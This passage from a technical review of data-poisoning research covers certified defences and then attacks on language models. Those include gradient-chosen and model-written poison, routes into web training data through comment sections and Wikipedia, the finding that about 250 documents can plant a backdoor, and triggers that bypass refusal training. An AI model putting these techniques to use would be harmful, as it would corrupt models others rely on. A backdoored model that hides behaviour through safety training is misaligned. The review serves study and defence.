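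### What the method could certify

Sosnin and colleagues compared their method, Abstract Gradient Training, with partition aggregation on images of digits with flipped labels. Partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees at every number of flips, but it took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took seconds. Partition aggregation used 3,000 models, each trained on an average of 20 images. The 2024 paper reports that its method usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but in its own tests each update took about 1.3 times as long on self-driving data and almost ten times as long on medical images.

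The medical test trained a small convolutional network on trusted retinal scans, then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a disease class that might contain poison. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before this second stage. With more wrong labels, the certificate could no longer show that using the suspect scans was better than leaving them out.

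Randomly mislabeling some of these scans lowered accuracy considerably, but it stayed above the certified limit. The results for backdoors were much weaker. Even with no poison in the training data, allowing a change of 0.009 to the test input cut certified accuracy to below 50%.

The same calculation can certify that a prediction would not change if up to n training examples were removed. In tests on a simple artificial dataset, Sosnin and colleagues found tighter limits for removing examples than for altering or replacing them, because the method does not have to allow for gradients invented by an attacker. A company could use this certificate to keep a model online after a few deletion requests without retraining it.

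### Solving the problem exactly

The 2025 extension also replaced interval arithmetic with *mixed-integer programming*, a method for optimisation problems that include yes-or-no choices. The attacker's selection of examples is a set of such choices, and equations describe every training update. The solver finds the lowest and highest value each parameter can actually reach.

Sosnin and colleagues tested this on *half-moons*, an artificial dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents. The model had ten parameters, the training set had 128 points, and the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the combined width of the ranges for all ten parameters after 14 updates.

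| Method | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Simplified linear version of the equations | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact equations, five updates at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact equations, whole run at once | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Interval arithmetic overestimated the width by a factor of 22. The researchers retrained the model once for each possible flip, and each exact limit matched the result of at least one flip. The certificates for predictions were still slightly too conservative, because no single flip can push all ten parameters to their limits at once.

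Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, removed this last gap. They put the attack, all the training updates and the final test into one optimisation problem and maximised the number of test errors directly. The solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and a proven upper bound on the errors any attack could cause. If the attack reaches that bound, it is the worst possible and the certificate is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the bound is still a valid certificate.

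The attacker in this work knows everything, including the parameters at each step. Each altered example takes the original's place in the batch order, and the starting parameters are fixed, so the certificate covers only one random seed. If the owner retrains with a different shuffle, the solver has to run again.

Every model in the experiments was a single linear layer trained on 80 to 320 examples. Given one hour and a half-moons dataset of 100 points, the solver proved which attack was worst for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it could only give an upper bound on the damage. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the bounds loosening as the attacker is allowed more flips, though there are also 1.2 billion ways to flip six of 100 labels.

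Earlier methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified 0% accuracy in all of these experiments. These methods give much better limits with large batches, so the small datasets put them at a disadvantage. Nobody can yet compute the exact answer for a larger network, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

| Method | Budget | Model | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation (worked example) | Nine added points | 100 models voting 60–40 | The prediction stays the same |
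| Abstract Gradient Training, household electricity use | Small changes to all 10,000 examples in a batch | Network with one hidden layer of 50 units | A meaningful limit on the error |
| Abstract Gradient Training, retinal scans | About 600 wrong labels in a batch of 6,000 | Last layer of a small convolutional network | Accuracy no lower than before the second stage |
| Abstract Gradient Training, steering angles | Changes of up to 0.01 to 300 labels in a batch | Last layers of a convolutional network | A limit on the steering error |
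| Exact method, half-moons | Up to five flipped labels out of 100 | Linear classifier with nine features | The exact worst accuracy |

Abstract Gradient Training covered the convolutional networks only because their earlier layers were frozen during training on the suspect data. These results help a developer who adapts a trusted model, but they do not extend to a deep image network trained from scratch on poisoned data. Of the methods in the table, only partition aggregation scales to that case.

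### Attackers who watch the training

A certificate that assumes the attacker prepares all the poison in advance may not cover one who reacts during training. Sosnin and colleagues say the exact method covers both. With a fixed seed, an attacker who knows everything can compute the parameters beforehand, so watching them during training adds no information.

Watching does help when the examples arrive at random. Bose, Lessard and colleagues addressed this kind of attacker in 2025, in *Keeping up with Dynamic Attackers*. The one-parameter model shows how a limit can hold however the attacker reacts. Suppose each new example has a 10% chance of coming from the attacker, who can see w and choose any label up to 6, while clean labels are always 1. With η = 0.1, the expected next value of w is at most

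0.9w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6) = 0.9w + 0.15

If the average of w over many runs is at most 1.5, it is still at most 1.5 after the next step. Since w starts at 1, this average can never pass 1.5, whatever the attacker has seen or planned, although w may go higher in an individual run.

### Counting the labels an attacker must change

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how many labels an attacker would have to flip. Their attacker knows that the victim uses a linear classifier, but not its loss or training method. They define the *robustness* of a target as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the target the attacker's class.

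Computing this number is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for all cases. They calculate a lower and an upper bound instead. For the lower bound, they divide the data into small groups, find the fewest flips each group needs on its own, and add up the results. A classifier that works for the whole dataset also works for each group, so the true number cannot be smaller than this sum.

Flipping very few training labels can change a model's prediction. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, two flipped labels were enough for some linear classifier to misclassify a particular 0 as a 4. Across 15 public datasets, average robustness was as low as 3%.

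Neither limit guarantees how a particular learner will behave, though. After those two flips, the victim's training might still produce a different classifier that fits the labels and reads the digit correctly. A learner that does not fit every label can also fail after fewer flips than the definition requires. For example, a training set might have four points at x = −1, 1, 2 and 10, with the first labelled −1 and the others +1, and a target at x = 3.5. Under the definition, an attacker needs two flips to get the target classified as −1. But if the victim fits a straight line by least squares, flipping only the label at x = 10 changes the target's score from 0.56 to −0.04.

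### Certificates that include the trigger

Voting can also protect against backdoors if the owner adds noise to the test input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) builds on *randomised smoothing*, which averages predictions over many noisy versions of the input. Rose and Oprea also add noise during training. Each model trains on a random sample of the data with noise in the inputs and labels, then classifies a noisy copy of the test input. The final prediction is the class with the most votes.

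Random sampling gives some protection by itself. Suppose each model in a voting ensemble trains on 50 random draws from 1,000 examples, of which five are poison. About 78% of the samples contain no poison, since 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78, so poison can move at most 22% of the votes on average. If there are two classes and the clean vote is 80–20, the winner keeps at least 58%. If the clean vote is 70–30, the winner is guaranteed only 48%, which is too low to certify the prediction.

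Noise helps with the remaining 22% of samples. If the attacker changes an image only slightly compared with the noise, the noisy poison looks much like a noisy version of the original, so a model trained on it will tend to vote the same way. Noise in the test input likewise hides a small trigger. Rose and Oprea measure these differences with *f-divergences*, a family of formulas for how far apart two probability distributions are. They calculate a limit for each source of randomness and combine the limits automatically. Earlier work needed a new proof for each combination.

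The attacker's budget in Rose and Oprea has four parts: the number of altered training examples, the change to each input, the change to each label, and the change to the test input. The attacker may replace examples but cannot add or remove them. The method can report every combination of the four that leaves a prediction unchanged, so the owner can see, for example, how many more altered images the model tolerates if each change is smaller. The proof concerns the average vote over all possible samples and noise. The owner has to estimate that average from a limited number of trained models, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

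## 2021–2026: poisoning language models

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Developers first *pretrain* it on billions or trillions of tokens, many of them from the public web, and then fine-tune it on smaller sets of instructions and answers. Anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to pretraining, but they usually don't know who will train on the page or with what architecture and settings. Attacks on language models seem to depend much less on these details than attacks on image classifiers, which lost much of their strength when the attacker guessed them wrongly.

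Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the poison on it in advance. But in most recent attacks on language models, the attacker does not use this knowledge to write the poison.

### Choosing words with gradients

Early poisoning attacks on language models used knowledge of the training process. Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts, so a gradient may indicate a change that does not correspond to any word. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by using gradients to choose which words to replace. The poisoned examples did not contain the phrase that would later trigger the wrong output, so a defender could not find them by searching for that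 phrase.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to pretraining. They wanted a model to learn a secret response to a secret prompt, both made of random tokens, without either appearing in the training data. They used gradient matching, with the secret prompt and response in place of a mislabelled target image. At each position in a poison text, they assigned a probability to every token in the vocabulary and fed the model the corresponding blend of tokens. They adjusted these probabilities to bring the poison text's gradient closer to that of the secret prompt and response, then used them to sample real tokens.

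An attacker can treat a word position as a mix, such as 70% "dog" and 30% "cat". The mix is not text, but the attacker can change it gradually, for example to 71% and 29%, which makes gradient descent possible.

Bouaziz and colleagues designed this for dataset owners who want to detect whether someone has trained a model on their data. The owner must know the victim's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and architecture, and must pretrain a surrogate to compute the gradients. In one test, they made poison for four secrets and trained a model with 360 million parameters from a new random start. The poison made up 0.003% of the training tokens. On 5 billion tokens, that is about 290 texts of 512 tokens, counting repeats.

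Each secret response was a single token, and a secret counted as learned if that token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so this would happen by chance about once in 2,500 tries. The best results had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ of occurring by chance, which is roughly the probability of all four secrets succeeding by chance. This is very strong evidence that the model trained on the poison, but weaker evidence that an attacker could control its output, because a token can be among the top 20 and still be unlikely to appear. Bouaziz and colleagues found that putting the secret directly into the training data worked better.

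Defenders can use gradients on text with less computation. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* approximates influence functions without repeated Hessian calculations. It scores the training examples of a 400-million-parameter summarisation model in under an hour on one GPU. Attackers could adapt this approximation or metagradients to choose existing texts as poison, but simpler methods already work well.

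### Poison written by another model

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the poison and used no gradients. Their attacker wants a model to mention a chosen thing, such as a particular country or year, whenever it does a certain task, such as writing a poem from a title. A second language model scored how naturally each poisoned answer included the mention, and the attacker kept the best of up to three attempts.

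Researchers added 10 poison examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mixture. The poison was meant to make the models insert an unwanted mention into their output. On tasks involving poems, 11 of the 12 models did so more than 70% of the time under the most effective of 16 poison designs. The average rate across all models and designs was 39%, compared with less than 0.5% on unrelated tasks.

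The design of the poison examples mattered more than the size of the model. Mentioning the attacker's chosen target five times in each poison example, rather than once, roughly doubled the success rate. The success rate fell from 34% for 100-word outputs to 12% for 1,000-word outputs.

These results probably overstate the danger to a developer with varied data. The 1,000 clean examples did not include any from the attacked task, so the fine-tuning data had nothing to counteract the poison. The attack also depended on computing the loss only on the answers. Sun and colleagues found that it was much less successful when the loss included the instructions as well.

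### Getting text into a web dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways to get poison into training data. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses instead of files, so an attacker who buys one of those addresses can change what later users download. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, which most pretraining datasets include.

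Estimates of how much an attacker could alter through Wikipedia vary widely. According to a later summary of that work, an attacker might manipulate 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, which implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of Dolma's tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Wikipedia's share at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version. The two shares are measured in different units, but they differ by a factor of about 60.

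Graf and colleagues studied a more widely available route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced the real comments in their own copies with test comments. They then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The test comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% |
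| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these shares gives 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This figure is an upper estimate in one respect, because it assumes the attacker could post on every page with comments. Some sites require an account, and moderators may delete comments before a crawler visits.

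The same calculation ruled out online advertisements, because their text does not appear in the pages that crawlers save. Graf and colleagues also tested using a language model to rewrite the web text before training. Rewriting removed nonsense strings but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

### 250 documents

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. Larger models appeared safer under this assumption because they train on more data, and even 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

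The researchers pretrained models of four sizes from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much data and on twice as much. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poison document contained a passage of ordinary text, the trigger and a string of random tokens. The documents did not depend on the victim model's architecture, starting parameters, learning rate or data order.

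Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the text is as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. Perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poison documents, but the attack failed with 100.

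| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poison documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues tested only three counts of poison documents, so the final results alone don't rule out a threshold that rises slowly, for instance from 110 documents to 240. The training curves are stronger evidence against such a rise. The backdoor had developed to a similar degree in all models that had seen the same number of poison documents, especially in the runs with 500.

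Graf and colleagues combine the figure of 250 documents with their own estimate and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million web pages. This probably makes the attack look too easy, because the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, whereas the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words. The lowest poison rate in the models they trained themselves was 0.001% of tokens. For the largest model, that is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments as long as the test comments.

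### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

In the one-parameter model, the 99 clean points offset most of the poison point's effect because all 100 points acted on the same parameter. But a trigger can act on parameters that the clean data barely affect.

Suppose a model predicts w for ordinary text and w + v for text with the trigger. The correct answer for ordinary text is 1, and the poison examples have an answer of 6. Ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so its gradient with respect to v is zero and it cannot change v. If there is enough clean data to keep w close to 1, and the learner trains on one example at a time with η = 0.01, each poison example closes a hundredth of the gap between v and 5. After n poison examples,

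v = 5(1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This is 63% of the way to 5 after 100 poison examples, 92% after 250 and 99% after 500. The formula does not include the number of clean examples.

Unlike the toy model, a real network uses most of the same parameters for triggered and ordinary text. The toy model therefore suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their fraction of the training data, but it can't predict the threshold or show that the threshold stays constant for much larger models.

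### Spread, order and learning rate

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further experiments by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a different backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German. They varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch from 10% to 50% and used a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

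The number of poison examples again predicted success much better than the poison fraction did. However, the attack needed more examples when each batch contained a lot of poison. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, so packing the same examples into fewer updates makes them less effective. When they trained on batches made up entirely of poison, the backdoor became strong after four batches of 1,024 examples, or about 4,100 in total, so 250 is not a universal number.

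They also started this test from three different points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. The model learned the backdoor about equally fast each time, although it had seen four times as much clean data by the last point as by the first.

For fine-tuning, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poison examples required. They fitted a formula to the results, in which k is the number of poison examples and n is the size of the whole dataset:

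success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

With 30 poison examples, the formula gives 80% for 1,000 examples and 76% for 100,000. Three or four more poison examples make up the difference. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so this one may not hold far outside the range they tested.

The extra clean data in this experiment was all harmless. The training data also included harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, but always exactly as many as there were poison examples. Souly and colleagues therefore showed that harmless instructions do not dilute the backdoor, but they did not test what would happen if a developer added thousands of extra refusals.

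The order of the training data mattered more in fine-tuning. Poison worked best when spread evenly. At the start, it was mostly ineffective because later clean training weakened the backdoor. At the end, it needed about 100 examples, and it did little if the learning rate fell towards zero. It is hard to explain why 20 poison examples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues think the clean training may have moved the parameters to a point from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

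The learning rate also changed the number of poison examples required. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch languages, a success rate above 80% took 20 poison examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth of the highest. An attacker who does not know the learning rate can compensate by supplying a few times more poison, which is much easier than compensating for a wrong guess about the architecture when attacking an image classifier.

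### Whether the poison survives later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining must survive the fine-tuning that turns the model into an assistant. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the behaviours they planted endured through later training, and that the nonsense backdoor needed only 0.001%. Souly and colleagues describe a more mixed outcome, in which the nonsense backdoor survived but backdoors meant to bypass safety training mostly did not.

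The researchers' own backdoors weakened with further training. Continued pretraining on clean data weakened the German backdoor slowly, while fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples almost completely removed the one in Llama. Simulated safety training taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 removed nearly all of it from Pythia. This test favoured the defender, who knew what kind of behaviour to train against.

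Larger models may keep backdoors better. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Anthropic study unrelated to the image attack of almost the same name, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. However, they had planted these backdoors after pretraining.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison, which had no trigger and made models prefer one of two companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in model size, the behaviour the poison caused and the stage of training at which it was introduced, so they don't settle how persistence depends on size.

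### Damage to the model as a whole

All these attacks target particular outputs. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* instead examines how much worse a model becomes on ordinary text as the poison fraction p increases.

If the loss is smooth and the clean model is at its minimum, the damage should be proportional to p². Write L for the average loss on clean data and M for the average loss on poison. The learner minimises

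(1 − p)L(θ) + pM(θ)

At the clean minimum θ₀, the gradient of L is zero, so the only force on the parameters is p∇M. As with the implicit derivative, the minimum moves by about −pH⁻¹∇M, where H is the Hessian of L. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move d does not raise it in proportion to d. It rises by ½dᵀHd, which gives

damage ≈ ½p² ∇MᵀH⁻¹∇M

In the one-parameter model, with clean answers of 1 and poison answers of 6, the best fit is w = 1 + 5p and the clean loss is 12.5p², where p is the poisoned fraction of the data. Doubling p from 1% to 2% quadruples the clean loss, from 0.00125 to 0.005.

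The paper tested this on language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some of the poison taught the models to produce random characters after a trigger, and some taught them to switch to French. For each poison fraction p, the researchers compared the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model. The relative increase in perplexity was close to a power law, pᵃ, but the exponent a was not a whole number. It changed during training and was larger for larger models at the end of their planned training.

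The largest model's listed budget of 39.9 billion tokens is twice what the paper's formula gives. Since the exponent also changes with training time, some of the difference between model sizes may come from longer training.

A model that stops before reaching its minimum can depart from the square law in a simpler way. Suppose clean training stops at w = 0.9, and poison moves w down by 5p. The clean loss is then

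½(0.1 + 5p)² = 0.005 + 0.5p + 12.5p²

The damage now has a part proportional to p as well as one proportional to p². The two parts are equal at p = 4%, so a power law fitted to results near that point would have an exponent of about 1.5. A fractional exponent over a narrow range is therefore not proof of anything unusual. The paper uses a linear term like this to explain the behaviour of its smaller models, but argues that it cannot account for the larger ones.

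### The proposed cause

The explanation for the larger models relies on directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Training for a time T mostly learns the directions with curvature above about 1/T and leaves the flatter ones unfinished. If there are a great many nearly flat directions, then as training continues, the error from incomplete learning of the clean data shrinks as T^(−β), while the poison's influence grows as T^γ because it reaches more of the flat directions.

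When the clean error is the main source of the linear term, the damage has roughly the form

pT^(γ−β) + p²T^(2γ)

The two terms are equal when T^(β+γ) = 1/p. Substituting this value of T gives damage proportional to pᵃ, with

a = 2β/(β + γ)

For example, β = 1 and γ = ½ give a = 4/3. Doubling the poison would then multiply the damage by about 2.5 instead of 4. When β is very large, clean learning finishes quickly and a approaches 2.

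The paper presents this as a hypothesis, which assumes that the training runs happened to last about as long as the two terms take to balance. Curvature measurements of one model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens, show many nearly flat directions but do not establish that these directions caused the exponents.

The firmer result comes from a simplified regression model that the researchers could solve exactly. In this model, rare examples carry a lot of information, so the learner caps the influence of each example. A higher cap preserves more useful information but gives poison more influence, and the best compromise depends on p. The exponent is 2 − 2/q with plenty of data per parameter and q/(q + 2) with little, where q is larger when extreme examples are rarer. At q = 2, these are 1 and ½, and simulations agree with both. Scarce data makes small amounts of poison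 more harmful in this case because a parameter that receives poison may have few clean examples to correct it.

### Counting documents and measuring shares

A fixed number of documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, while general damage depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. For the model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents make up 0.00016% of the data. Even if general damage were directly proportional to the fraction, it would be only a ten-thousandth of the damage from 1.6% poison. The theory was tested at much larger fractions, and according to the paper, its law may not extend to very small ones. But Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored Pythia on standard benchmarks and found no significant loss of ability.

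In the toy model with a trigger, v depends on the number of poison examples, and w depends on how much of the data pulls it away from 1. The same distinction applies to public poisoning campaigns such as Poison Fountain, which encourages website owners to serve poisoned text to the crawlers that collect training data. If many pages connected the same trigger to the same behaviour, a few hundred that got through filtering might be enough. If they contained unrelated errors, the campaign would have to affect a noticeable share of the dataset, and 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Developers can also use samples of a public campaign's poison to build a filter.
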